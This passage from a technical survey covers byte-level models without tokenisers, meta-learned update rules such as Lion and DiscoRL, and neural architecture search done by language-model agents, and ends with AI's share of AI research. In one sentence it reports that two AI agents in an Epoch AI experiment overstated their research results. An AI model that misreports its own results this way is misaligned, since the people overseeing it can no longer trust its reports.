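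In the same comparison, H-Net's method scored 1.386, worse than evenly spaced cuts at 1.376. But the test used transformer layers in the encoder and decoder, which Hwang and colleagues had found to be by far the worst choice for H-Net, because it relies on layers designed to compress their input. *SOMBRERO* (Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues, 2026) reports that in larger models with suitable layers, H-Net beat even spacing by more than 0.2 bits per byte.

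Neitemeier and colleagues also doubt that the similarity formula works for the reason its designers gave. Random lists of numbers have a similarity near zero, so at the start of training every boundary probability is near 0.5 and is hard to change. They suggest the formula helps mainly by delaying decisions until the encoder has learned something useful. When they applied the smoothing to every byte instead of every chunk, a simpler formula with no assumption about similarity worked almost as well.

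They then added a prior of their own, a penalty that pushes cuts towards bytes the model finds hard to predict:

$$(1-P_{t+1}-p_t)^2$$

where $P_{t+1}$ is the probability that the model gave to the actual next byte. If the model gave it 0.9, the boundary probability should be about 0.1. With about a billion weights, their complete design scored 0.657 bits per byte and H-Net 0.670, though nearly all of the gain came from the smoothing. With 2.2 billion weights the two were level (0.613), even though the cuts in the new design still fell on much harder bytes. H-Net's own cuts had also moved towards hard bytes as it grew. This is a small example of the bitter lesson in its milder form. At both sizes, the two designs did better on average in standard tests than transformers with tokenisers and the same computation.

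The compression target now involves more human choices. In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026) raise it during training from 5 to 6.5 bytes per chunk. Average accuracy in their largest model rose from 51.1% to 51.7%. For this schedule they had to set a starting target, a final target, a warm-up period, a threshold and a rate of acceleration, whereas H-Net has one number.

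Wang and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on bytes, without first splitting text into tokens. When their one-billion-weight model copied text, attention in its middle layers concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words, even after the team had removed the spaces. The team could then merge groups of about four bytes in seven of the 28 layers with little loss and no retraining. A network evidently forms something like tokens even when no one builds them in, but it spends computation on every byte while doing so.

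### Why leading models keep their tokenisers

No leading model is publicly known to have dropped its tokeniser. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 announcement from LMU Munich, says that byte models "have not yet become a viable alternative" in practice.

People still use tokenisers partly because models that read raw bytes tend to need more computation. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, byte transformers did better than tokenised ones with the same number of weights, but worse when both were given the same amount of training computation. H-Net avoids most of this extra computation in theory, though Hwang and colleagues estimate that training with their software may take up to twice as long as training an ordinary model. Most byte models are also slow to use because they generate text one byte at a time. Zucker (2026) points out in *tokenizers v1* that running a tokeniser takes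 very little computation compared with running the model it serves.

Another reason is that the largest byte models trained from scratch are still small by current standards. Aleph Alpha, a German company, has trained one with 7 billion weights, and Kong's *EvaByte* describes one with 6.5 billion. The boldest result so far comes from Cartesia, which helped to develop H-Net. Its *From Tokens to Bytes I*, from October 2026, reports that a newer H-Net matched an open transformer of 3 billion weights with a tenth of the computation and data. Better training data and methods could explain part of this gain, but if most of it holds at ten or a hundred times the size, the economic argument for tokenisers will be hard to defend.

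Developers also reuse weights from earlier models. Solar Open 2 was built with weights from its predecessor, which required an identical vocabulary, according to its report. Changing the tokeniser would have meant giving up the weights that turn tokens into numbers and back.

Conversion may weaken that last obstacle. The *Nature* study that LMU Munich announced turned existing models into byte models with less than 1% of the usual training. On tasks such as reversing or spelling words, the converted version of Olmo 3, an open model, scored 78.1 and the original scored 54.3 (何, 2026, *AI聊天機器人學會「逐位元」閱讀 精細理解文字能力大躍進*). The converted models were slightly worse at writing code that worked on the first try. The largest had about 8 billion weights, but in November *One Byte, One Token* reported converting a Qwen3.8 model with 27 billion. That model kept most of its abilities and got better at handling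 letters, but it became slower and lost some of its knowledge about characters.

For many users, replacing the tokeniser with learned chunks is a poor trade. Reasoning models can often get around the spelling problem by writing a word out letter by letter before they answer. Designers would also lose some direct control. Solar Open 2's developers can write a single rule that guarantees every number reaches the network as separate digits. With learned chunks, they would have to encourage this through the training data or another penalty, then check whether it had worked.

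## Learning rules discovered by training

People invented AdamW and Muon, but a computer can also find an update rule by training networks with many candidate rules and favouring the ones that help the networks learn best. Researchers call this meta-learning. People no longer write the rule itself, but they still choose the tasks used to test the rules and the score used to compare them.

### Two nested loops

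In the inner loop, a network learns a task by updating its weights $\theta$ according to a rule. The rule has its own parameters, $\eta$, which the inner loop does not change. The outer loop adjusts $\eta$ so that networks learn better.

Suppose a network has a single weight that starts at 0, and its error is $(\theta-1)^2$. The rule is gradient descent, and the only adjustable number is the step size $\eta$. One inner step gives

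$$\theta'=0-\eta\cdot 2(0-1)=2\eta,\qquad \text{error}=(2\eta-1)^2$$

With $\eta=0.1$, the weight moves to 0.2 and the error is 0.64. The outer loop computes the derivative of this error with respect to $\eta$, which is $4(2\eta-1)=-3.2$, so a slightly larger step size would reduce the error. This derivative is called a meta-gradient because it passes through the learning process itself. If the outer loop raises $\eta$ to 0.26, the next network's weight moves to 0.52 in one step and its error is 0.23.

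In a real system, $\eta$ may be all the weights of a second neural network, and the inner loop may run for millions of steps. Differentiating through all those steps at once takes too much memory, so researchers differentiate through a short stretch of them at a time. Evolution is an alternative that needs no derivatives. It copies promising rules, changes the copies at random and tests them.

### Evolving programs

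In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to evolve whole learning algorithms. Each candidate was a short program with one part to set up its variables, one to make a prediction and one to learn from the correct answer. The programs could use 65 operations from school mathematics, but no derivatives and nothing specific to machine learning. The search repeatedly picked a few programs at random, copied the best of them with a random change, and deleted the oldest program in the population.

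This search rediscovered backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight in a network contributed to the error, but only with considerable help. Real and colleagues generated the data with small two-layer networks, allowed only the operations that such networks need, and fixed the programs' length to that of a known solution. When a program had to fit only one dataset, evolution produced programs with the right weights written into the code. With 100 datasets, no single set of weights worked for all of them, and evolution produced code that learned the weights.

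A separate experiment dropped these restrictions and started from empty programs, which it evolved to tell apart two kinds of object in tiny photographs. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program beat a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. The best program later got 84.1% right on the full-size versions, against 82.2% for the network. It had evolved several techniques that people already knew, such as adding noise to the input and combining the weights from different stages of training. Some human assumptions remained. For instance, the programs handled one example at a time, so evolution could not find methods that work on batches.

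Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, narrowed the search to the update rule and started it from AdamW. It used about 3,000 days of computing on single Google chips. Many evolved rules kept improving on the small test tasks while getting worse on larger ones, so the team kept only rules that still beat the baseline when the tasks grew 10 and then 100 times larger. The winner contained some odd steps, including an arcsine, which people removed by hand because they made no difference. The result, called Lion, fits on one line:

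$$u=\operatorname{sign}(0.9\,m+0.1\,g),\quad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\epsilon\,(u+\lambda\theta),\quad m\leftarrow 0.99\,m+0.01\,g$$

Here $g$ is the current gradient, $m$ a running average of past gradients, $\epsilon$ the step size, and $\lambda$ a small number that shrinks the weights. The sign is +1 or −1, so apart from the shrinking, every weight moves by the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. Earlier handwritten rules also used the sign but did not average the gradients in this way. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes another evolutionary search that found sign-based updates, though it tested its rules on runs of only 500 steps.

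Google uses Lion in the model that predicts clicks on its search adverts. Chen and colleagues also found that Lion raised the accuracy of Vision Transformers by up to two percentage points. Its advantage for language models is doubtful, and people have so far found better update rules for them than this search did. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned eleven rules separately, which matters because Lion works best with about six times as much weight decay as AdamW. After tuning, the rules that treat each weight separately, including Lion, were on average less than 1.2 times as fast as AdamW. Muon and other handwritten rules that treat a layer's weights as a matrix were about 1.3 times as fast on small models, falling to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights.

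### Letting the rule choose what to predict

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a game, and learns from rewards. A reward may come long after the action that earned it, so most handwritten algorithms have the agent learn a value function, which predicts the total future reward from each situation. The agent improves this prediction by bootstrapping, which means moving it towards the sum of the reward just received and the prediction for the next situation.

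Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested whether an outer loop could come up with these ideas unaided. In their method, Learned Policy Gradient, the agent outputs a probability for each action and a list $y$ of 30 numbers to which nobody has assigned a meaning. A second network serves as the rule. It works backwards through a stretch of play, using the rewards, the probability of each action the agent took, and the lists $y$ before and after. It then outputs $\hat\pi$, which says how strongly to raise or lower the probability of that action, and $\hat y$, a target for the list. The agent's weights change by

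$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta D\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y\big)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, $D$ measures the mismatch between the list and its target, and $\alpha$ sets how much that mismatch counts. The rule never receives the picture on the screen or the identity of the action. This is a hard prior that people built in, and it lets one rule train agents for games with entirely different screens and controls.

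The outer loop used just 15 toy environments, mostly small grids with objects to collect. Agents that then used the frozen rule to learn Atari video games surpassed human players on 14 games, although handwritten algorithms such as A2C still did better overall. The list $y$ had come to encode something very like a value function. A small network could recover the true values from $y$ almost as well as from a handwritten value function. It could also recover values that gave less weight to distant rewards, which it could not do accurately from the handwritten function. A version of the method that was given an ordinary value function did much worse on the toy environments.

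The choice of environments mattered a great deal. Adding environments with simple chains of decisions, where the first choice determines a reward at the end, significantly improved the results on Atari. Oh and colleagues suggested that researchers might eventually build suitable environments instead of rules, and warned that a rule could pick up unintended biases from its environments.

### DiscoRL

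Five years later, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published a much larger version, DiscoRL, in *Nature*. It works as follows:

1. An agent plays a game and outputs its action probabilities, an ordinary estimate of how valuable each action is, and extra predictions with no preset meaning.
2. A rule network, which starts with random weights, takes in these outputs and the rewards, and produces targets for the action probabilities and the extra predictions.
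3. Training moves the agent's outputs towards the targets.
4. Many agents do this in parallel, each in its own game but all with the same rule network. The outer loop measures how well the updated agents play and uses meta-gradients to adjust the rule network.

At first the targets are meaningless and the agents learn nothing useful, but the rule improves over time. The researchers then freeze the rule and use it to train new agents from scratch.

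Oh and colleagues first ran the outer loop on 57 Atari games. The resulting rule, Disco57, also trained agents well on two collections not used to discover it: ProcGen, which has program-generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. The team then added both collections to the training set, for a total of 103 environments, and discovered a second rule, Disco103. They tested both rules on three more games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beat or rivalled the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks and improved with more environments. The 46 added environments were also more varied and difficult, so the improvement can't be attributed to their number alone.

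Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, credits Disco103 with state-of-the-art results on Atari and ProcGen, but both were in its training set. Each new agent still had to learn its game from scratch, using a rule that had already adapted to those games. Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban are therefore a better test of whether the rule is general.

The search took a lot of computation. According to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), discovering Disco103 used 2,048 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips for 60 hours, equivalent to about 14 years on a single core. Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps per Atari game, or 34 billion steps in total.

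People still choose the games, the rewards and the outer objective, which is for agents to earn more reward. They also design the agent's network and the form of its outputs. The ordinary value estimate, for example, passes through a fixed formula that compresses large numbers, so that 99 becomes about 9.1. A handwritten optimiser, Adam, still turns the targets into changes in the agent's weights, and a handwritten procedure mixes stored experience with new. The discovered rule replaces the most inventive part of a reinforcement learning algorithm, which is deciding what an agent should predict and how it should use the predictions.

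### Replacing the games with random networks

GREMLIN, which Gaspard published in November 2026, tests whether discovery needs games that people made. Each of its games is a set of neural networks with random weights. The state of the game is 32 numbers, and on every turn the agent picks one of four actions. One network computes the next state. Another picks a "correct" action for each state, and a third scores the state that follows. The reward is

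$$r=-\tfrac12\,[\text{action differs from the correct one}]+\tfrac12\,f(\text{next state})$$

where the bracket is 1 if the actions differ and 0 if they match, and the score $f$ lies between −1 and 1. A game lasts 128 turns.

Many random games contain nothing to learn, so Gaspard trained a version of DQN, a standard handwritten algorithm, on each candidate. He kept a game only if DQN beat simple strategies such as always repeating one action. Sixteen of the games that passed became the training set. A person still designed the family of games, the form of the reward and the filter, but not any individual game.

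The trained rule produced better agents than the untrained rule on all 26 test games: the sixteen random games used in training, four new random games and six games designed by people. DQN did better than the trained rule on 25 of the 26. The gap was small on the random games. Agents trained by GREMLIN averaged 96% on the four new ones, on a scale where random play is 0% and DQN is 100%. The games designed by people were much harder for GREMLIN. The table gives average final scores over five agents, where higher is better.

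| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Scores varied widely between the agents behind these averages. In Space Invaders, three of GREMLIN's agents scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN, while the other two scored 19 and 34, far below the untrained rule.

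GREMLIN shows that a rule can learn something general from games that nobody designed individually, but not how good such a rule could become. It reports only one discovery run, with 225 million steps of play, about 150 times fewer than Disco57 had. The random games also reward the agent on every turn, so they may train the rule little on distant rewards. Gaspard points out that the filter may also favour DQN, since it kept only games that a close relative of DQN could learn.

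The table also shows that Disco103 lost to DQN on four of the six games. Its discovery had used Atari games, but with agents that had large convolutional networks, saw the screen and trained for at least 20 million steps. The agents in this comparison had small networks, received the contents of the console's memory and trained for 4 million steps. A discovered rule's advantage can apparently depend on the kind of agent and the length of training that people tuned the search for.

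### Learning beside a partner

Disco103 came from games with a single learner. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, ran over 1,800 experiments to test how well it works when a partner is learning at the same time. In one short navigation experiment, the team's score rose by 1.07 during training. The researchers then paired the trained agent with a copy of its partner from before training, and this pair scored 0.12 less than the two agents had before training. The team's gain must therefore have come from the partner's learning, or from habits that worked only between the two trained agents.

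With eight times as many training steps, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a handwritten algorithm for teams, and its agents also improved more with unfamiliar partners. The difference was larger in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. MAPPO's agents scored 18.5 with the partner they had trained with but only 3.0 with new ones, while Disco103's agents scored 10.0 with new partners. MAPPO's agents collided or blocked each other 28% of the time, compared with 13% for Disco103's.

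Luo and Li call their findings "laws", which is too strong for results from a few small simulations. The agents trained with Disco103 and MAPPO also differed in their networks and in how they reused old experience, so the learning rule may not explain all of the difference in results.

### What the discovered rule computes

Anyone who knows some algebra can read Lion's update rule, but DiscoRL's rule is a neural network, so researchers have to work out what it does by experiment. Oh and colleagues found that the extra predictions track the fairly near future, including large rewards and how undecided the agent will be about its actions. Luo notes that their analysis concerned Disco57. Disco103 also carries a memory from one update to the next throughout an agent's training, and nobody had established what that memory was for.

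Luo tested this by resetting the memory to zero after every update. In Catch, a simple game with a falling ball, agents with the memory intact learned well when all rewards were multiplied by anything from a thousandth to a thousand. With the resets, they no longer learned well when the multiplier was below one. The memory evidently helps the rule cope with very small rewards, at least in this game. In a simplified Breakout, the rule worked at all five reward scales tested even without the memory.

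Luo also gave new agents a memory from an agent that had trained with rewards a million times larger than theirs. The new agents scored 0.53, where 1 is perfect play, if the memory could keep changing, and 0.02 if Luo restored the old memory after every update. With a memory from an agent that had trained with the same small rewards as theirs, they scored about 0.9 either way.

Some of the rule's apparent abilities come from the handwritten parts around it. When Luo reversed the controls in Catch halfway through training, Disco103's agents recovered much better than DQN's. But when both algorithms stored the same amount of past experience, DQN did slightly better.

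These experiments show when the memory matters, but they don't give a formula for the rule. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that converting learned rules into formulas works poorly for rules with a memory or many inputs. Disco103 has a memory, so it is poorly suited to this. Language models can instead propose rules as readable code, as in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), where people hold the agent's network, the optimiser and the training loop fixed. Goldie and colleagues found that language models need to try far fewer candidate rules than evolution if they start from a good existing rule.

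## Architectures designed by search and by AI agents

In neural architecture search, people write the update rule and a machine designs the network, the reverse of most work on learned update rules. The search has three parts. The search space is the set of networks the program may consider. The search method picks which one to try next, and the evaluator scores it, usually by training it briefly and testing it on held-out data.

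### Search spaces that people built

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, two Google researchers, brought the idea to wide attention in 2016. They used one neural network, called a controller, to design image networks one choice at a time. For each layer, the controller picked a filter height and a filter width (each 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels), a number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64), and which earlier layers to take input from. A program then trained the resulting network and measured its accuracy, and reinforcement learning made the controller more likely to repeat choices that had produced accurate networks. Ignoring the connections between layers, a 15-layer network could take $(4\times4\times4)^{15}=2^{90}\approx10^{27}$ forms. The controller generated 12,800 networks, which were trained using 800 graphics processors, and the best one classified small photographs about as accurately as the best human designs.

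In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar picked networks at random from two standard search spaces, one for images and one for text, a check that many studies had skipped. The random networks did about as well as those found by the leading search methods, probably because people had filled these spaces with parts they already knew to work, such as small convolutions and skip connections. Much of the credit for an automatically designed network belonged to the people who had chosen those parts.

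*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) gives a sense of how much the search space can matter. It compares random search in einspace, a very broad space that other researchers defined with a grammar of basic operations, with random search in a much narrower space that a language model built for each task. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

| Task | Broad space, 1,000 networks tried | Narrow space, 160 networks tried |
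|---|---|---|
| Identifying a language from encoded words | 12.99% | 0.46% |
| Classifying tiled photographs | 69.10% | 11.28% |
| Predicting the result of a chess game from a position | 38.54% | 33.51% |

The language model also chose the training settings, so the search space doesn't explain the whole difference. But when Jeong and colleagues used einspace's settings to retrain the networks their full method had produced, the error on tiled photographs was 18%, compared with 37% for a network that evolution had found in einspace. Within the narrow spaces, random search and evolution each did better on three of the six tasks, as Li and Talwalkar would have predicted.

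### Agents that write the network's code

A language model can write a network directly as code, so nobody has to list the possible parts in advance. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, describe a simple version of the loop that most recent systems use:

1. The agent reads a log of its earlier experiments.
2. It proposes one change to the network and writes down why the change might help.
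3. It edits the code and trains the new network.
4. If the score beats the best so far, the change stays. Otherwise the agent undoes it.

They ran this loop for ten weeks and about 100 experiments on an unusual vision transformer, whose attention compares features instead of positions in the picture. One early change produced about 80% of the total gain on a set of small photographs. Dozens of later proposals achieved very little. Progress resumed after the researchers let the agent look up papers and make deeper changes to the code, but they changed several things at once, so it is unclear which helped.

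The fourth step can miss changes that help only in combination. Suppose change A alone lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, change B alone lowers it by 0.1, and the two together raise it by a full point. The agent would try and undo each change separately, and never find the pair. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's tendency to make small, safe changes to this rule. People wrote the rule, so they influenced the designs without choosing any of them.

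### Genesys and ASI-Evolve

*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) introduces Genesys, a larger system that looks for alternatives to the transformer. Some of its agents propose a new block, which is the group of operations that a language model repeats from layer to layer. Others criticise the proposal, write the code and decide which designs deserve training. Genesys scores a block $B$ by its average performance over $M$ tests and $K$ model sizes:

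$$F(B)=\frac{1}{MK}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\text{Perf}(B,D_i,S_j)$$

Here $D_i$ is a test and $S_j$ a size. Training every design at every size would take too much compute, so Genesys tries many designs at 14 million weights and fewer at each larger size, up to 350 million. It produced 1,162 new designs and trained 1,062 of them. On six of nine common tests, the best did better than comparable versions of GPT-2 and Mamba2, a human-designed alternative to attention.

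Getting working code was a major obstacle. Cheng and colleagues had Genesys store each block as a tree of smaller units, so that an agent could replace one unit without changing the rest. Compared with asking a model to write the whole program, this raised the share of proposals that led to a valid design by about 86 percentage points.

In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) gave their agents a narrower problem, improving linear attention, and tested the results on larger models. Linear attention's computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. The agents started from DeltaNet, a human design that compresses earlier text into a memory of fixed size. Over 1,773 rounds, they wrote new designs and tested them in models of about 20 million weights. Promising designs advanced to tests at 340 million weights, where 105 beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues then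 trained five of these at 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Design | Designer | Eight tests used in the search | Six other tests | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | people | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | people | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 | people | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | agents | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
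| HierGateNet | agents | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 |
| ContentSharpRouter | agents | 56.44 | 45.19 | 51.61 |
| PathGateFusionNet | agents | 56.62 | 44.63 | 51.48 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | agents | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 |

The best design beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points overall. Xu and colleagues point out that this is nearly three times Mamba2's gain of 0.34. However, the best design gained 1.52 points on the tests that had guided the search and only 0.25 on the others. The average gains across all five designs were 0.77 and 0.29, so some of the improvement is probably specific to the tests that guided the search. The table also has no error margins, which matters when the differences are this small.

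All five designs send information along several paths, some for nearby text and some for distant text, and weight each path according to the content. A softmax would normally set these weights, but they would have to add up to one, so giving more to one path would take some away from the others. FusionGatedFIRNet instead gives each path its own gate between 0 and 1, so the local and distant paths can both be fully open. The agents could not write the low-level code that makes such designs run fast on a graphics processor, so these designs may run slower in practice than human designs that engineers have optimised.

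### Letting a language model build the search space

The narrow search spaces that Jeong and colleagues tested came from AgentNAS, a system that combines a language model with conventional search. The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main experiments, first tries up to 160 designs and keeps the best. It then turns that design into a frame with up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each slot. This gives up to $8^{20}\approx10^{18}$ combinations, and an evolutionary search tries up to 160 of them.

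AgentNAS did better than every published method on 11 of 17 tasks, most of them small. The language model's own design had already done so on ten, so the search played a modest role. When Jeong and colleagues repeated six of the tasks ten times each, the search significantly improved results on three, while average results were slightly worse on the other three.

On one task, predicting how fluid flows through a porous material, Jeong and colleagues tried three versions of Claude. All three proposed a Fourier neural operator, a type of network that people had invented for equations like the one that governs this flow. In the space that Sonnet built, every alternative for the central layers mixed the features in the same way, so the search had no choice to make there. Opus, a larger model, included a lighter variant. The search selected it, and the result improved. A language model had taken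 over listing the parts, but its list limited the search just as human lists had.

### Better architecture or better settings?

An agent that edits training code can also change the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the step size and the number of examples per update. Most studies don't separate the two kinds of change. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, 2026) separated them using 3,106 short training runs on small transformers. It compared an agent that could change anything, an agent that could change only the hyperparameters, random architectures with the default hyperparameters, and a network left unchanged.

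On English text, the untouched network scored 1.153 bits per byte, where lower is better. Tuning the settings lowered this to 1.147, and the agent with full freedom reached 1.123, so changes to the architecture account for 81% of the improvement. On SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of characters, tuning alone worked better. The untouched network scored about 0.596, the agent with full freedom 0.586 and the agent that only tuned settings 0.581. Wijaya thinks the standard architecture was already close to ideal for such short, regular strings, so the freer agent wasted many of its 100 experiments per run. The results for proteins were too close to show which approach was better.

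Wijaya describes architecture search on SMILES as counterproductive, which slightly overstates the result. The tuning agent improved significantly faster, but the difference in final scores could be chance. On English text, the agent's advantage over random architectures was also not statistically significant, but with only three to five runs of each kind, the study could easily have missed a real advantage.

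The agent arrived at different architectures for text, molecules and proteins, yet all 41 of its useful changes carried over to the other two domains with a loss of less than 1%. Wijaya concludes that the architectures differed because of the order in which the agent happened to try changes, not because of the requirements of each domain. But the whole search improved scores by only 2.6% on text and 1.7% on molecules, so a loss just under 1% would cancel much of the gain. Most of the measured losses were much smaller, which makes the conclusion plausible for networks of this size.

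### Changing a network while it trains

All these systems change the network between training runs. In *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), the company doubleAI describes an agent that intervenes during a run. The agent reads the network's internal values, looks for what the network is failing to learn, and then changes the data, the objective, the update rule or the architecture. It often writes a short program and inserts it as a new layer, which doubleAI calls a code layer. Gradient descent continues to train the rest of the network, including how much it relies on each code layer.

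In one experiment, a transformer learned to carry out classical algorithms on inputs of certain sizes but failed on the sizes in between, even after twice as much training. With code layers, its accuracy on the in-between sizes rose from 33% to 79%. In another experiment, the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted as the agent and added a code layer to itself that reads its internal values. Its accuracy on two mathematics competitions rose from 64% to 71%.

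Classical algorithms suit this method unusually well because each can be written as a short, exact program. That makes the mathematics result more interesting, although the gain is smaller. Code layers bring back the written rules that learned features had replaced, but a language model now writes them and the network learns how much weight to give them. People also still design the tokeniser and the main training objective in nearly every language model, although doubleAI calls architecture "the last hand-designed piece".

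### Where human knowledge comes back in

Xu and colleagues gave ASI-Evolve about 150 notes drawn from 100 papers on efficient attention. Before each proposal, the system looked up the notes that seemed most relevant. The researchers also traced where the ideas for its designs came from.

| Source of the idea | All designs | The 105 that beat DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Notes from human papers | 51.7% | 48.6% |
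| The system's earlier experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| New | 10.1% | 6.6% |

These shares imply that about 4% of the new ideas led to one of the 105 winners, compared with 7% of the ideas that built on earlier experiments. The 4% rate is imprecise because it rests on only around seven successes, but human papers clearly supplied much more than the agents invented. The true human share is even larger, since many of the earlier experiments had started from the notes. Genesys also drew on a library of 297 papers that people had picked.

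Leaving out the notes would not remove this influence. Without any hint to do so, Wijaya's agent made several queries share one set of keys and values, as Solar Open 2 does. It also added gates to another part of each layer. Wijaya says the agent reached these ideas "independently", but both were well known, and the language model behind the agent had very probably been trained on text about them.

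Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *The FIL Hypothesis*, argue that human knowledge matters most when each test is slow. If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and there is time for $M$ tests, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^M$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.001 and the project lasts 30 days. Running one test a minute allows 43,200 tests and makes success practically certain, while running one a day allows only 30 and gives about a 3% chance of success. Advice that raises $p$ to 0.02 would increase that chance to 45%. Testing a new architecture can take hours or days, which explains why Xu and colleagues wanted their agents to start with notes.

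Rozanov and colleagues tested whether human advice helps language models write kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a graphics processor. The models wrote a kernel, received the test results and tried again. In the version with advice, they also received hints from people that depended on whether the code had failed to compile, crashed, given wrong answers or run too slowly. With the hints, the share of correct kernels from gpt-oss-120b, the best model in the main comparison, rose from 0.21 to 0.33. All six models in that comparison wrote correct kernels more often with the hints, but the hints did little to make the kernels faster.

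The hints helped models with more training on code much less. They raised the share of correct kernels from 0.02 to 0.12 for a general Qwen3 model, but only from 0.22 to 0.23 for a version with extra training on code, which had evidently already learned most of what the hints contained. Rozanov and colleagues did not vary how long the models waited for results, so their experiment is better evidence for the value of hints than for the theory about slow tests.

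### AI research inside the leading laboratories

Google has put the results of such a loop into production. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent in which Gemini models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the best ones become starting points for further proposals. The agent found a way to divide up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini that made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the operation had taken up about a twentieth of the training time. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google now regularly uses the agent to design its AI chips, and engineers have built a circuit the agent designed into the next generation.

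These improvements make the same calculation faster, so they don't change what the network tends to learn. They are also easy to check, because a program can test whether new code gives the right answer and time how long it takes. Inventing a better way to train a model is a harder test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. The gap is large, although this is only one technique and newer models that had already seen it did better.

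AI is much further along in writing code. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. Google had seen no significant acceleration in its overall progress. A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the lack of significant acceleration reported in October. The term explains only part of the tension. The article uses it for AI that helps scientists build the next models, while others reserve it for development that needs no people.

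Anthropic's figures suggest faster change. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that, as of August 2026, AI completed 26% of the company's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

These figures are compatible with Epoch AI's result because they measure how much of the work AI completes, not how good its ideas are. Researchers with many ideas and too little time to test them will make faster progress if AI writes the code and runs the experiments, even if it rarely produces a good idea.

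### Who chooses the question and the test

The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of who decides what the code is for. The table separates these decisions for systems that design networks.

| System | Question | Test | Range of possible designs | Individual designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's controller | people | people | people | machine |
| Genesys | people | people | open, with a library that people picked | machine |
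| ASI-Evolve | people | people, with marks from a language model | open, starting from DeltaNet and notes on papers | machine |
| AgentNAS | people | people | machine | machine |

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, published its *Technical primer* on 30 November 2026. The primer describes a similar division of work between people and agents at the leading companies. Agents write and run code, fix infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

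People can keep choosing the question after an experiment has begun. Safdar and Saadeldin recorded each human intervention in their ten-week experiment. People never picked a hypothesis or wrote code, but they twice rewrote the instructions to push the agent towards bolder structural changes. The second time, they added five example directions, and the agent later tried a version of each. The agent chose every experiment itself, but people had largely set the range of ideas it chose from.

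Machines can also evaluate the designs. In ASI-Evolve, Xu and colleagues scored each design partly on accuracy and partly on a language model's rating of how complex, efficient and original its code was. As the search went on, their scoring formula compressed the differences in accuracy, so the language model's rating had more influence on which designs the agents built on.

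## Who decides the order and difficulty of training tasks

Training a network also requires choosing which tasks to train it on and in what order. Researchers first followed the practice of teachers and put easy examples before hard ones. Some recent systems let a second network, or the model being trained, choose instead.

### Easy examples first

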